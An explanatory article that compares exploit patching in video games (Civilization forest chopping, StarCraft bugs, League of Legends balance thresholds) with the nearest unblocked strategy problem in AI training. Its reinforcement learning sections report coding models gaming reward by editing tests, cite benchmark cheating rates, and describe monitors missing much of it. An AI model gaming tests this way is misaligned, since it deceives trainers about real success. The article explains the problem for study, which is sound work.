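# Exploit patching in games and the nearest unblocked strategy problem in AI alignment

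## Rules, scores and those who optimise them

Exploit patching means changing a game's rules, code or prices so that players no longer benefit from a way of winning or profiting that the developers never wanted. Theorists in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want, describe a similar-looking difficulty called the nearest unblocked strategy problem. Both start with a written score and a player or AI system searching for the easiest way to raise it.

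A game's rules attach payoffs to actions. The designer writes them with a particular way of playing in mind, which is the designer's *intent*. The rules express only part of that intent, because nobody can write down in advance everything players should and should not do. An *optimiser* is anything that searches for the option scoring highest on some measure, such as a player trying to win or a community of players pooling what they have found. These players search for what works under the rules as written, so they can find strategies the designer never intended.

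### The forests of Civilization III

Civilization III is a turn-based strategy game in which the player builds an empire of cities on a map of tiles. Firaxis made the game, which came out on 30 October 2001. Cities turn units of production, which players called shields, into buildings and armies. Workers improve the land around the cities, and a worker who chopped down a forest sent 10 shields to the nearest city. Later in the game, a technology let workers plant forests too.

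Soren Johnson, a designer on the series, described the result in his 2011 *Game Developer* column, *Water Finds a Crack*. Because players could replant chopped forests, the best strategy was to keep a worker planting and chopping on every tile of the empire for endless production. The problem came from combining two reasonable rules, a bonus for clearing land and the ability to replant it, rather than from a programming error.

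In a forum thread titled *Forest Harvest! Must change on patch?*, a player soon worked out that a civilisation with the "industrious" trait, under a democratic government, needed two workers to plant a forest in one turn and two more to chop it down in the same turn. Four workers therefore produced 10 units a turn from a single tile and eight produced 20, a rate of 2.5 units per worker that did not fall as the player added workers. Salvor (2001), in *Late game worker rush*, found the same loop and noted that an ordinary city labourer could match this rate only on a mine or a special resource, and that workers ate no food and never became unhappy. The loop helped most in cities that corruption, the game's drain on output, had left almost useless. The player stefano recommended it for those cities in *Lumbers for corrupted cities*, since the chopping bonus arrived in full. However, the bonus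 did not count towards wonders, the game's grandest buildings, and a civilisation without the speed advantages needed about ten workers to produce the same 10 units.

Stefano admitted that the method was boring in the long run. Johnson calls it mind-numbing and says it killed the fun for anyone who wanted to play as well as possible: "Given the opportunity, players will optimize the fun out of a game." Some players in the forum thread saw no problem, since anyone who disliked the trick didn't have to use it.

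The developers closed the loop 38 days after release with version 1.16f, which Civilization Fanatics' Center's *Civilization III Info Center* dates to 7 December 2001. The official change log, which a player later reposted in the forum thread *C3X*, covers the change in one line: "Shield bonus from clearing forest can only be received once per game." Players took this to mean once for each tile. News of the change spread slowly. Salvor posted the discovery as new that same month, and someone in the thread admitted planting and harvesting one square for several turns while wondering why it had so little effect.

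A player in Salvor's thread described a friend who sent idle workers to plant forests around his allies' cities, which cut the allies' food and slowed their production. The earlier fix to the chopping bonus could not have prevented this. The change log for version 1.21f, from April 2002, lists a fix for a "forest planting on enemy territory exploit". There is no evidence that the first fix led anyone to start planting forests this way, and the friend may have been doing it all along.

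Johnson thinks designers can rarely foresee such things, because a game is too complicated for its makers to predict how thousands of people will play once they start comparing notes online. The Civilization team's phrase for this was "water finds a crack". Much of the searching is communal, with one person doing the arithmetic and posting it for everyone else to read. Individual players optimise less consistently. *Change is Hard* (Chen, Bisberg and colleagues, 2026) followed 4,830 people who played both League of Legends, which rewards specialising in a few characters, and Teamfight Tactics, which rewards repeatedly switching plans. Players' taste for variety or specialising tended to carry over from one game to the other, although the games rewarded opposite habits.

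### Metagames and patches

Civilization III shipped without multiplayer, so players who chopped forests were competing only against the computer. In a competitive game, a strategy's value also depends on what opponents are playing. Players call the mix of strategies currently in use the *metagame*, or meta, but they use the term loosely. *Metagame Autobalancing for Competitive Multiplayer Games* (2020) notes that in the card game Hearthstone it usually means the decks that are popular or strong at the moment, while in the space game EVE Online it also covers diplomatic alliances between players.

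A deck's win rate depends on the mix of decks it faces. Suppose a new deck wins 60% of its games against the most popular deck and 45% against everything else. Its overall win rate passes 50% once the popular deck makes up more than a third of the field. Ambitious players then switch to the new deck, the old favourite becomes less common, and the new deck wins less often because it meets fewer of the opponents it beats. *A Framework for Predicting the Impact of Game Balance Changes* (Saravanan and Guzdial, 2024) describes this cycle of strategy and counter-strategy as a way for a game to balance itself to some extent. The cycle can also fail. One strategy may beat everything, or the metagame may settle on strategies that nobody enjoys facing, and then people stop playing.

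Gamers use the word "patch" for almost any update. Version 1.16f of Civilization III, for example, included corrections to typing errors and new options for the colour-blind. The patches that matter for exploits are changes to rules, code, prices or rewards that a developer makes in response to unwanted play. Riot Games releases balance patches every two weeks for League of Legends, a game in which two teams of five fight and each player controls one of about 170 characters, called champions. A change that strengthens a champion is called a buff, and one that weakens it is called a nerf.

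Riot has even published numerical triggers for balance changes. *When the Rule-Maker Runs the World Championship* (Kwak, 2026) sets out the criteria from 2020 for the two big international tournaments. Before each game, the teams pick some champions and ban others, and a champion's presence is the share of games in which a team picks or bans it. Riot nerfs a champion whose presence reaches 90% in one patch, or 80% in two consecutive patches. Below 5%, it considers the champion too weak for professional play, though that alone does not guarantee a buff. Under these criteria, Riot can nerf a champion just because teams pick or ban it often, without any bug or accusation of cheating.

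Saravanan and Guzdial mention the "Juggernaut patch" for League of Legends as an infamous update that drastically shifted the metagame in ways its developers had not intended. They built a system that simulates large numbers of Pokémon battles after a proposed change, so that developers could see likely shifts before players did.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a way of training an AI system by scoring what it does. The system has a *policy*, the rule by which it chooses its outputs or actions. In a language model the policy amounts to a set of probabilities over what to write next, and a long run of such choices makes up one attempt at a task. Training repeats a short cycle:

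1. The policy produces a number of attempts at a task.
2. A program, a person or another model gives each attempt a number, the *reward*.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the policy so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely.

After many thousands of rounds, the policy mostly produces behaviour that scored well. The optimiser here is the training process, which makes high-reward behaviour more likely whether or not the model has any concept of winning.

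Programming is a popular subject for such training because a computer can score the answers, so the training can run at enormous scale without human readers. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, describes how engineers usually build the tasks. They take a public software project in which a reported fault was later fixed, and restore the version from just before the fix. The model gets this old code and the fault report. Its reward depends on tests, which are small programs that check how the code behaves. The engineers choose tests that fail on the old code and pass on the fixed version.

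The trainer wants a correct repair but measures only whether the test passes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as the value of an attempt under the true objective minus the reward it receives. If a real repair has a true value of 1 and a reward of 1, its gap is 0. An attempt that passes the test without repairing anything has a true value of 0 and a reward of 1, so its gap is −1. The training algorithm uses only the reward, so it treats the two attempts alike.

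### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means earning high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a coding model that cannot make a program pass a test might edit the test until the program passes.

Another example with invented numbers shows how training can make this a habit. Suppose that on a hard task, 1 attempt in 100 repairs the fault, 4 edit the test and 95 fail. Suppose also that each round of training doubles the weight of every attempt that passed, relative to those that failed. After seven rounds, about 17% of attempts are real repairs, 70% are edited tests and 13% are failures. The pass rate has risen from 5% to 87%, but there are still four edited tests for every repair, because the reward is the same for both. Real training is messier, but the example shows why a rare trick can become the most common result on problems where honest success is even rarer.

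*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often finished models cheat on tests. It uses existing programming tasks, with the tests altered to contradict the written instructions. In one example, the instructions call for a function that recognises prime numbers, but a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. A program that follows the instructions must fail, so any pass means the model cheated. The models could edit the test files but were told to leave them unchanged, and to stop and report any test that looked wrong. On the harder set of tasks, with tests that contradicted each other, OpenAI's GPT-5 still passed 54% of the time. When Anthropic's models cheated on these tasks, they edited the tests in more than 79% of cases.

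Those are models from 2025, and some newer ones do much better. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports the first results of a different benchmark, from the AI safety startup Gray Swan. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the reward 0.8% of the time, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and at least 10% for models from several other developers. The choice of task probably matters a lot too. Gui tested nine models, not including those two, on deliberately hard problems, and nearly all of them searched for a copy of the official fix instead of working one out. Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) state in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* that the industry lacks a general solution.

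One common safeguard is a *monitor*, a program or second model that reads an attempt and flags unwanted behaviour, during training or in use. Monitors make mistakes. When Zhong and colleagues set language models to watch for cheating, the models caught 86 to 89% of it on short, single-file problems but only 42 to 65% on larger projects.

In this comparison, the game designer corresponds to the AI trainer, and players looking for exploits correspond to the training process. In both settings, someone forbids one bad way of scoring, and the search may then move to the most similar way still open. People make the comparison because games offer decades of patches whose effects anyone can look up, and trainers are now making similar repairs to coding agents. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), improving models may still discover shortcuts that are hard to anticipate after engineers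 have removed the obvious ones.

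## What counts as an exploit

In Civilization III, planting and chopping forests was an exploit even though it involved no programming error, though other exploits do begin with one. Players also use "exploit" for characters that win too often and for tricks that developers later decided to keep.

A bug used for gain is a programming error that a player turns to their advantage. In Super Puzzle Fighter II Turbo, each player clears coloured blocks to send blocks to the other's side, and loses if their own side fills to the top. Every twenty-fifth piece is a diamond, which clears all blocks of one colour but normally sends far fewer across than clearing them by hand. David Sirlin, a game designer and tournament player, describes a bug called the diamond trick in *What Should Be Banned?*, a chapter of his book *Playing to Win*. The trick makes the diamond send more blocks than clearing by hand,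 and a player who doesn't use it has almost no chance against one who does.

In *Breaking the Rules*, a chapter of their textbook *Rules of Play*, Katie Salen and Eric Zimmerman (2003) define a degenerate strategy as a way of playing that uses a weakness in a game's design to guarantee success. The weakness doesn't have to be a bug. In one of their examples, a player can beat a fighting game by repeating a single technique, ignoring the elaborate system of moves the designers built. The player breaks no rule, so this isn't cheating, but Salen and Zimmerman think it violates the spirit of the game, much like a tic-tac-toe player who puts off losing indefinitely by claiming to be still thinking.

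The spirit of a game depends on who is playing. Friends might admire the one-technique trick when someone uses it on the computer but resent having it used on them. When people discovered they could play Pac-Man by memorising routes, some thought this spoiled the game, while others thought it was a better and more demanding way to play. Requiring "guaranteed success" also seems too strict. A strategy can bring slow but reliable gains, without guaranteeing a win, and still remove the choices that made the game worth playing.

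Some options are merely too strong. The designer wanted players to have a certain weapon or character but misjudged how much they would gain from using it. This is a balance problem, and designers usually fix it by changing a number.

Some unintended techniques improve the game. In the shooter Starsiege: Tribes, players found they could slide across the enormous maps at great speed by jumping repeatedly as they ran downhill. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, the sequels gave this "skiing" its own control and taught it in tutorials.

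An exploit is a way of scoring well that the rules or code permit but the designer did not want. Skiing could have counted as one at first, because the developers had planned a fairly slow game. It stopped being one when they chose to build on it.

### Dominant strategies

Game theorists define dominance by comparing payoffs. Let u(s, t) be the payoff a player gets from strategy s when everyone else plays t. Strategy s is *dominant* if

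u(s, t) ≥ u(s′, t)

for every alternative s′ and every t. In words, s does at least as well as anything else the player could do, whatever the others do. Skeleton Code Machine's *What is a degenerate game state?* uses a stricter version, in which one strategy dominates another only if it always gives a better result, and suggests that dominance may sometimes, but not always, be an example of degenerate play.

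Two characters from Super Street Fighter II Turbo show how players use the word differently. Sirlin explains that the game was never designed to handle the air fireball of Akuma, a hidden character, and that most other characters cannot beat him. Old Sagat is less extreme. Nearly all experts rank him in the top three, but they disagree about whether he is the best. He beats half the cast, including Ken, with little effort.

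The win rates below are invented to fit that description. Each cell gives the row character's chance of beating the column character, and the "rival" is another top character.

| | Akuma | Old Sagat | Rival | Ken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akuma | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Old Sagat | 0% | 50% | 45% | 90% |
| Rival | 0% | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| Ken | 0% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

Akuma has the highest number in every column, so picking him is a dominant strategy. Without Akuma, there is no dominant strategy, because the best choice against Ken is Old Sagat and the best choice against Old Sagat is the rival. Anyone who might meet Old Sagat still has no reason to pick Ken, who never does better than the rival and does much worse against Old Sagat. If nobody played Old Sagat, Ken and the rival would do equally well.

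Players often call a character like Old Sagat dominant because he crowds out so many others. In his *Game Developer* column, Soren Johnson uses the word in much the same way for Civilization's strategy of covering the map with tiny cities and for the "tank-mage" of online role-playing games. The name comes from Ultima Online, where some characters could wear heavy armour and cast powerful spells, and so displaced most other kinds. Johnson objects that players have nothing left to decide once one strategy is always right. He wants decisions that are right in some circumstances and wrong in others, with a wide grey area in between.

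A dominant strategy isn't always a fault. In a racing game, driving forwards beats driving backwards whatever the opponents do, and nobody wants that changed. A strategy can also be unwelcome without being dominant. The designers of Command & Conquer wanted players to plan steadily and develop gradually, but players learned to build a group of tanks quickly and destroy the opponent's base before its defences were ready. Salen and Zimmerman write that this "tank rush" ruined the game for many people who wanted a longer conflict. The rush also led players to invent new defences, which gave them more strategies than before.

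### Endless lives, walls and saved games

In Super Mario Bros., a player can collect one extra life after another by bouncing a turtle shell against a staircase of blocks. Johnson says the team put this trick in on purpose, though it looks like a classic exploit. Shigeru Miyamoto, the game's designer, confirmed that it was intentional to the magazine Famitsu in 2010, according to The Escapist's *Miyamoto Reveals Super Mario Bros. Development Secrets*. The developers had tested extensively to decide how hard the trick should be, but players were much better at keeping it going than they had expected. When Nintendo remade the game for its Super Famicom console, the developers kept the trick but set a limit of about 128. One of them, Sugiyama, recalled this in an interview with Nintendo's president, Iwata, in *Too Difficult Even for a Developer*, and admitted that some players might have been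 disappointed.

Morrowind, a role-playing game, improves a character's skills through repetition. Running into a wall for hours raises the Athletics skill, and jumping over and over raises Acrobatics. Neither trick relies on a bug or harms an opponent. Whether the strategy is dominant depends on what counts as payoff. If only skill and safety matter, running into a wall is hard to beat, but if boredom counts against it, most people would do better playing the game normally. Many players spent hours on it anyway, and Johnson thinks players undervalue their own time. When deciding whether to remove a trick, he considers whether it crowds out other ways of playing or creates an endless grind, or whether it is a fun alternative or a quick shortcut for someone who needs help. By those standards, running into a wall is a good candidate for a patch, but the turtle shell trick isn't. Johnson assumes,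 surely correctly, that Morrowind's developers didn't want people running into walls, but he quotes none of them.

Reloading a saved game is harder to classify. Chance affects battles in Civilization, so a player who lost one could load an earlier save and fight again until the result was better. A computer calculates its "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. In Civilization III, Firaxis stored the seed in the saved game, so repeating an attack after reloading gave the same result. Johnson's column presents this as a way to remove the temptation to reload. Some players were grateful, but many missed being able to reload for a better result, and some thought the game was cheating them by repeating the same defeat. The change log in the forum thread *C3X* shows that version 1.21f let players switch off the stored seed.

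Johnson had given another explanation in March 2002, in the forum thread *Remarkably predictable random combat*. He wrote that Firaxis saved the seed for debugging, not to prevent "reload cheating". If the game crashed when a swordsman attacked a spearman, the programmers needed to repeat exactly the same fight to find the fault. The forum post is probably better evidence than the column, since Johnson wrote it nine years earlier and within months of the game's release. If the post is accurate, Firaxis blocked reload cheating by accident and only later treated the block as a useful deterrent. Players in the thread were arguing about whether the company was right to police them.

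### When to ban a technique

Tournament organisers usually can't change a game's code, but they can ban things. Sirlin says a ban must be enforceable, discrete and warranted.

A ban is enforceable if organisers can reliably detect or prevent what it prohibits, and discrete if they can completely define what it prohibits. A ban on a particular card in Magic: The Gathering is discrete because a player either has the card in the deck or doesn't. Sirlin's example of a ban that isn't discrete is one on "camping" in shooters, which means sitting in one place for too long. If a server punishes anyone who stays in one zone for three minutes, and camping is the best tactic, players will stay for 2 minutes 59 seconds.

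Sirlin thinks hardly any ban is warranted, because players nearly always find a counter and removing the best tactic often leaves everyone using the second best. Even the diamond trick doesn't warrant a ban, because both players get their diamonds at about the same time, so one can use the trick to cancel the other's. Akuma does warrant a ban, and American tournaments banned him with almost no debate. Top players in Japan have an unwritten agreement not to pick him, and they mostly avoid Old Sagat as well. Sirlin considers the agreement on Old Sagat barely reasonable, even with ten years of tournament results to support it.

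StarCraft, Blizzard's 1998 strategy game, has several techniques we can test these conditions on. Its workers travel between a base and nearby minerals, and during development they kept getting stuck in traffic. Patrick Wyatt, one of the programmers, explains in *The StarCraft path-finding hack* that he couldn't fix the movement code properly before launch, so he made workers ignore collisions on their way to or from the minerals, which he calls a dirty hack. Players then discovered that a worker ordered to mine a distant patch would walk straight through enemy units and buildings. The *Bugs* page on Liquipedia, a community wiki, says that all players use this "mineral walk" constantly and that tournaments allow it.

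Tournaments ban a related glitch that keeps up to twelve workers permanently stacked on one spot, even while they attack. The ban seems to meet Sirlin's conditions. The boundary is fairly clear, since workers on a legal mineral walk spread out as soon as they receive an order to stop or attack. Referees can look for stacked attackers in a recording of the match. The ban also seems warranted, because the stack can pass through any wall of units or buildings and attack on the other side.

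The "Hold Lurker" trick, by contrast, became legal again after a long tournament ban. Lurkers attack from underground, and players found command sequences that stopped them from firing when an enemy came into range, which made for better ambushes. According to Liquipedia, organisers lifted the ban because a player could get the same result by pressing "stop" repeatedly. They could define the forbidden commands exactly, but that definition didn't distinguish the ambush they disliked from one they permitted.

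A ban on reloading in a Civilization III competition would be hard to enforce. Someone playing alone at home can reload without anyone seeing, and has to load a saved game anyway to carry on the next day. Storing the seed helps, because the organiser no longer has to catch every offender, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. One player in the *Remarkably predictable random combat* thread argued that it only made cheating more tedious, and another pointed out that players could still change the seed. A ban might still be warranted in a contest, where a reloaded victory counts against other people's scores, but there is little reason to ban reloading when somebody is playing alone for fun.

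In a mailbag on *Playing to Win*, Sirlin later accepted imperfect enforcement for some rules. Some controllers have "turbo" buttons that repeat a press 60 times a second, and organisers of online tournaments can't catch everyone who uses them. He argues that if they allowed turbo, almost everybody would use it, whereas almost nobody does now. He makes this exception only for conduct outside the game system, and still wants exact rules for what players do inside it.

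### Working out the intent

Sirlin considers it irrelevant whether a game-breaking tactic came from a bug or from the design, so an organiser can apply his conditions for a ban using tournament results alone. A developer deciding whether something is an exploit also has to know what the designer intended, and developers often have no view about a technique until someone uses it. Wyatt, for example, wanted the workers to stop getting stuck, and his account mentions no plan for what should happen when a player sent one through an enemy's wall.

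Blizzard had to settle many such questions for StarCraft: Remastered, a 2017 edition with new graphics. Senior engineer Grant Davies told GameSpot that the team asked players whether some of the smaller quirks were bugs to fix or things they now relied on. Blizzard generally left the gameplay alone and kept the commonly used bugs and exploits, according to Woo's PC Gamer preview, *StarCraft*. Flying units called mutalisks can still stack on top of one another, which makes them look like a single target. The developers told Red Bull that even correcting the erratic movement of dragoons, which are large walking machines, would remove some of the randomness that made StarCraft what it was.

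Blizzard fixed two faults in StarCraft, according to *An interview with the devs of StarCraft Remastered*. Units called dragoons sometimes got completely stuck, and ships called valkyries stopped firing when too many were on the screen. Everyone the developers consulted agreed with these fixes. Players were divided on other quirks, Davies said, so Blizzard had to decide what it wanted from a game that people had been playing for 19 years.

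## The kinds of patch and what each one changes

To get rid of an exploit, a developer can fix a bug, ban the strategy, cap its use, weaken it, strengthen whatever beats it, change the rule that rewards it, or punish the people who use it. Some of these changes remove strategies that players could choose, while others only change how much players gain from each strategy.

### Taking strategies away

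Fixing a bug removes whatever the bug made possible. Honest players lose nothing unless they have come to rely on the bug, as StarCraft players rely on walking workers through walls. In *We Should Patch Our Games*, the game designer Burgun doubts that many people ever complain when a developer repairs a game-breaking bug. A fix can fail if the bug has several triggers and the programmers remove only the one that players reported.

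A ban forbids a strategy without changing the code. Riot Games adopted a general ban after the 2019 League of Legends World Championship. It had redesigned the champion Pantheon so late that professionals had less than one patch to play with him, and teams picked or banned him in every game of the tournament. Under the new rule, described in Riot's */dev* post on professional play, teams can use a new or redesigned champion at an international tournament only if it was available in the playoffs of all four top regions. In 2020, the rule allowed Lillia and excluded Yone. It is easy to enforce, but it excludes weak champions as well as strong ones.

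A ban doesn't change how well the remaining strategies do against each other, so players move to whichever does best. It also takes the banned option away from players who simply liked it. When Magic: The Gathering bans a card, anyone who built a deck around it has to rebuild, and Burgun points out that changes to physical games can cost players money.

A cap forbids a strategy only beyond some limit. If the strategy becomes more rewarding the more a player uses it, the best remaining choice is to stop just short of the limit, like the shooter players who would camp for 2 minutes 59 seconds. Competitive Pokémon players needed several successive limits on one move, Baton Pass. Caps work better when the designer doesn't mind moderate use. Nintendo, for instance, was content to let people collect about 128 lives in its Super Mario Bros. remake.

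### Changing what a strategy pays

Weakening a strategy lowers its payoff but keeps it available. Suppose one character wins 56% of games and the next best wins 52%. Cutting the first to 53% leaves it on top, while cutting it to 45% has almost the same effect as a ban. The designer has to hit a fairly small range in between. Riot Games aimed for that range in 2026, when players were putting mages in a position usually played by marksmen, who deal steady damage from a distance. Its *League of Legends Patch 26.16 Notes* said that mages would "still be viable, just not clearly dominant".

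Which number a patch changes also matters. In the shooter Halo 3, some players used the sniper rifle at close quarters, where they could aim and fire so fast that opponents could not counter them effectively. EGM's *Balancing Act* describes the fixes that Bungie, the developer, could have chosen. Random misses, slower movement or a longer reload would have made the rifle less special in the long-range role Bungie intended. Reducing the ammunition players could carry would "only fix the averages", according to Jaime Griesemer, a former design lead at Bungie, because the rifle would be just as deadly up close until the bullets ran out. Bungie instead raised the minimum time between shots from 0.5 to 0.7 seconds. That cut the maximum rate of fire by 29%, which hurts a player who needs a quick second shot at close range but hardly affects a sniper aiming carefully from a distance.

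A designer can also leave the strong strategy alone and strengthen something that beats it. This helps only if enough people play the counter. Suppose a strategy wins 60% of its games against most opponents and 45% against one counter. The strategy keeps a winning record until two thirds of the field play the counter. If the designer strengthens the counter so that the strategy wins only 35% of games against it, that share falls to two fifths.

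A patch that strengthens an option doesn't take away anyone's favourite, but the strengthened option can become the next problem. Before the 2018 World Championship, Riot wanted to see more of Kha'Zix, a champion who hunts isolated enemies, so it made one of his attacks slow opponents more. The change made him too strong. It also made him good at keeping enemies away from himself and his teammates, which was the opposite of what his players had chosen him for.

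Punishing users reduces a strategy's expected payoff by the chance of getting caught times the size of the penalty. If an exploit earns 100 gold, ordinary play earns 60 and the game catches one exploiter in ten, the fine has to exceed 400 gold to make the exploit worth less on average than ordinary play. A fine that large is hard on anyone who is fined by mistake. AI trainers face a similar trade-off when they subtract reward for behaviour that a monitor flags.

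In 2025, Riot tried an in-game penalty for lane swaps in League. Teams normally send one player to the top lane of the map and two to the bottom, but professional teams had started swapping them to avoid bad match-ups. Riot made the game detect early swaps and put the swapping team at a disadvantage. ONE Esports' *LoL patch 25.6 notes preview* reported that swaps had become much rarer and that the rule was triggering in 1% of regular games. Some of those players may have gone to the wrong lane by mistake. Matt Leung-Harrison, the lead gameplay designer, still wanted a more elegant solution.

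### Narrow patches and mechanism patches

A *narrow patch* forbids or penalises one specified strategy but leaves the source of its advantage in place. A *mechanism patch* changes the rule that gave the strategy its advantage. The swap detector was a narrow patch because teams still had the same reasons to avoid a bad match-up. Bungie's extra fifth of a second changed only one number, but it was a mechanism patch because close-range sniping had depended on the quick second shot.

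Civilization's oldest exploit shows the difference in more detail. Players covered the map with tiny cities, a strategy they called "infinite city sleaze". Each citizen works one tile around their city, and the city also works its own tile without needing a citizen, so an empire works one tile for each citizen plus one for each city. Johnson's *Game Developer* column compares 50 cities of size 2 with 5 cities of size 20. Both empires have 100 citizens, but the first works 150 tiles (3 per city) and the second only 105 (21 per city).

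Forbidding players to own 50 cities would have been a narrow patch, and so would a limit of 20. Under the first rule, a player could have founded 49 cities with the same 100 citizens and worked 149 tiles. A limit of 20 would have made 20 the number to aim for, since every city up to the limit still brought a free tile. It would also have stopped a player on a huge map from keeping a conquered neighbour's cities.

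Civilization IV instead charged maintenance for each city, at a rate that rose with the total number of cities. This example uses invented numbers and measures maintenance in tiles' worth of output instead of the money the game charged. If each city's maintenance is 0.02 tiles for every city in the empire, then with 50 cities it is 1 tile per city.

| Cities (100 citizens in all) | Tiles worked | Maintenance | Left over |
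|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 | 0.5 | 104.5 |
| 25 | 125 | 12.5 | 112.5 |
| 49 | 149 | 48 | 101 |
| 50 | 150 | 50 | 100 |

The best empire now has 25 cities. Dropping from 50 cities to 49 hardly helps, and there is no hard limit for players to stop just below. A player who wants 50 cities can still have them by accepting the penalty.

Johnson writes that building too many cities too early now crippled a player's economy, "killing ICS at long last". His account ends with Civilization IV, so it doesn't show whether the strategy returned in later games. Johnson calls 100 cities a management nightmare, but one reader replied that he had used the strategy in the related game Alpha Centauri to avoid management, by looking after four or five great cities and ignoring more than 200 colonies.

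Another change in Civilization IV took almost nothing away from players. In earlier games, a civilisation that produced 21 units of research a turn would have 105 after five turns, and a technology that required only 100 would use all 105. Players learned to lower their research just before a discovery and collect the difference as gold. They also visited every city every turn to avoid wasting food and production in the same way. If a narrow patch had stopped players from changing their tax rate on the last turn before a discovery, they would probably have changed it a turn earlier. The designers instead carried the surplus over to the next project, so players no longer had any waste to avoid.

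Readers of the column argued over a similar choice for role-playing games. In one game, some characters gain between 1 and 10 points of health at each new level. A bad roll lasts for the rest of the game, so players reload until they get a good one. Storing the random seed would prevent this, but a reader suggested removing the insultingly low rolls instead, since those drove people to reload.

Riot also moved from a narrow patch to a mechanism patch. In January 2026, *Patch 26.1 Notes*, by Cabreros and House, announced "role quests", which reward players for normal play in their own lanes, and Riot retired the swap detector.

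Mechanism patches carry their own risk because many other strategies usually depend on the same rule. Ian Schreiber, who teaches game design, told EGM that every change to a core mechanic throws the balance off because the old numbers no longer have the same effect. Early in 2017 Riot changed Ardent Censer, an item that League players buy to help teammates. Riot made a small preventive nerf before the item caught on, but at that year's World Championship the metagame still narrowed to protecting one damage dealer until late in the game. Riot concluded that strengthening one champion too much will at worst make teams pick or ban that champion every time, whereas a mistake in a shared system can cause another problem like Ardent Censer.

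Players also have to relearn the game after a big change. Burgun takes this problem seriously, and says that if a game's rules changed dramatically every day, nobody would get past the basics. He still thinks most patches are worth it, partly because new players get the better game and have nothing to relearn. He has less sympathy for players who miss an overpowered strategy after it is patched, and he worries about developers who change a game just to keep it fresh.

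### Deciding that a patch is due

David Sirlin told EGM that balancing a game mostly isn't data-driven, at least until the end, though it looks that way from the outside. For example, how often Chun-Li, a Street Fighter character, lands her throw depends partly on how fast she walks and how threatening her other moves are, so watching people play may be more useful than counting throws. Sirlin combines the opinions of top players with detailed arguments from a few people who dislike the current balance.

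Riot Games relies much more on statistics. In a 2019 */dev* post, it introduced a "champion balance framework" to make its decisions more consistent. The framework divides players into four groups and treats a champion as overpowered if it is too strong in any of them, but as underpowered only if it is too weak in all four. Sirlin and Schreiber, by contrast, both favour balancing a competitive game for its best players, since everyone else watches and imitates them.

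Riot described the thresholds most fully in a June 2020 */dev* post, and its later *Balance Blog Collection* still refers readers to that post. Some numbers may have changed since.

| Group | Too strong | Too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Average (Iron to Gold ranks) | Win rate above 54%, or above 52.5% if players ban the champion very often | Win rate below about 49% |
| Skilled (Platinum to Diamond III) | Win rate above 53.5%, or above 52% if players ban the champion very often | Win rate below about 49% |
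| Elite (Diamond II and above) | Win rate above 54%, or above 52.5% if players ban the champion very often; or a ban rate above 50% | Presence below 7.5% |
| Professional | Presence of 95% in one patch, or 85% in two consecutive patches | Presence below 5% |

The win-rate limit falls from the higher figure to the lower one as a champion's ban rate rises. The higher figure applies to champions with a below-average ban rate, and the lower one to champions that players ban at least five times as often as average. In 2019 the average ban rate was about 7%, so the lower figure applied from about 35%. For the two big international tournaments, Riot Games lowers the professional thresholds to 90% and 80%.

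The lower limit for Skilled players is probably 52%, as DigiStatement's *League of Legends developers balance framework update* reports, though Dot Esports' *Riot adjusting framework for how champions are considered overpowered* gives 52.5%. Riot Games' *Quick Gameplay Thoughts* puts the Elite limits half a point above the Skilled ones, and Dot Esports' *Riot is changing its criteria for how League champs are considered overpowered* gives 52.5% for Elite.

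Dot Esports also gives an example of the sliding limit. The champion Diana was winning 53.7% of her games among Average players, which wouldn't have been enough for a nerf on its own. But her ban rate was 23%, so she exceeded the limits Riot had just tightened and was flagged for one.

Riot first judged champions in Elite play by ban rate alone. That caught popular champions whom people hated facing, such as Akali, but missed strong supports and tanks, because players seldom ban them. Riot then widened the Elite group to get enough games to use win rates as well. The Elite limits are slightly looser because the best players can only face weaker opponents, which raises their win rates whichever champion they play.

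Professionals play only about 200 matches on a patch. An average champion that appears in 100 of them still has a nearly one in five chance of winning 55 or more. Riot therefore trusts professionals' choices more than their results. For the larger groups of players, it ignores popularity because people play favourites such as Yasuo whether or not those champions are strong.

Under the framework, Riot can also weaken champions that are within the limits. In late 2019, with no professional matches to prompt nerfs, Riot found that most of its changes were buffs. If everything keeps getting stronger, the game as a whole changes even when each buff looks reasonable. Riot now considers extra nerfs whenever more than half of its champion changes over successive patches are buffs. For these, it looks at the champion with the highest presence in each position in professional play, and at the one with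 the best combination of win rate and ban rate among Skilled players.

According to Riot's post, the thresholds identify which champion to change but not how to change it. Designers also use their own judgement about timing. In RFT.GG's summer 2026 interview *Mage bot through roaming supports is something we're not happy with*, Leung-Harrison said that mages in the bottom lane had high win rates in regular play partly because beginners could use them well straight away. Their use by professional teams had risen sharply for two or three weeks before teams learned to play against them, so he was unsure how hard to push back. Riot was considering better boots for marksmen, who needed them anyway. He also wanted to stop supports leaving the bottom lane to roam the map, but agreed that this risked bringing the old metagame back. In Wild Rift, League's mobile version, Riot considers an emergency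 fix for any champion that wins more than 56% of games across the board, according to Riot Games' */dev* post.

### Restricted play

Win rates and ban rates come from people who are already playing. Jaffe, Miller and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluating Competitive Game Balance with Restricted Play*, wanted designers to get feedback before that, and proposed a measure that works with computer players. Their method takes two equally strong players and forbids one of them to use some option. The other player can use everything, knows about the restriction and exploits it. If A is the unrestricted player and A_R is the same player under restriction R, then in a game that is fair to both sides

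fall in win rate = 50% − P(A_R beats A),

with a draw counting as half a win. The larger the fall, the more a player depends on the option.

This avoids a problem with counting how often people use something, which is that a rarely used option can still be important. Chess players move their knights far more often than their kings, but a player who could never move the king would be at a serious disadvantage.

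This small example uses invented win rates for Akuma, Old Sagat, the rival and Ken. Each player chooses a character without seeing the other's choice.

| Characters in the game | Forbidden to one player | That player's win rate | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | Akuma | 0% | 50 points |
| All except Akuma | Old Sagat | 50% | 0 |
| All except Akuma | The rival | 45.6% | 4.4 points |
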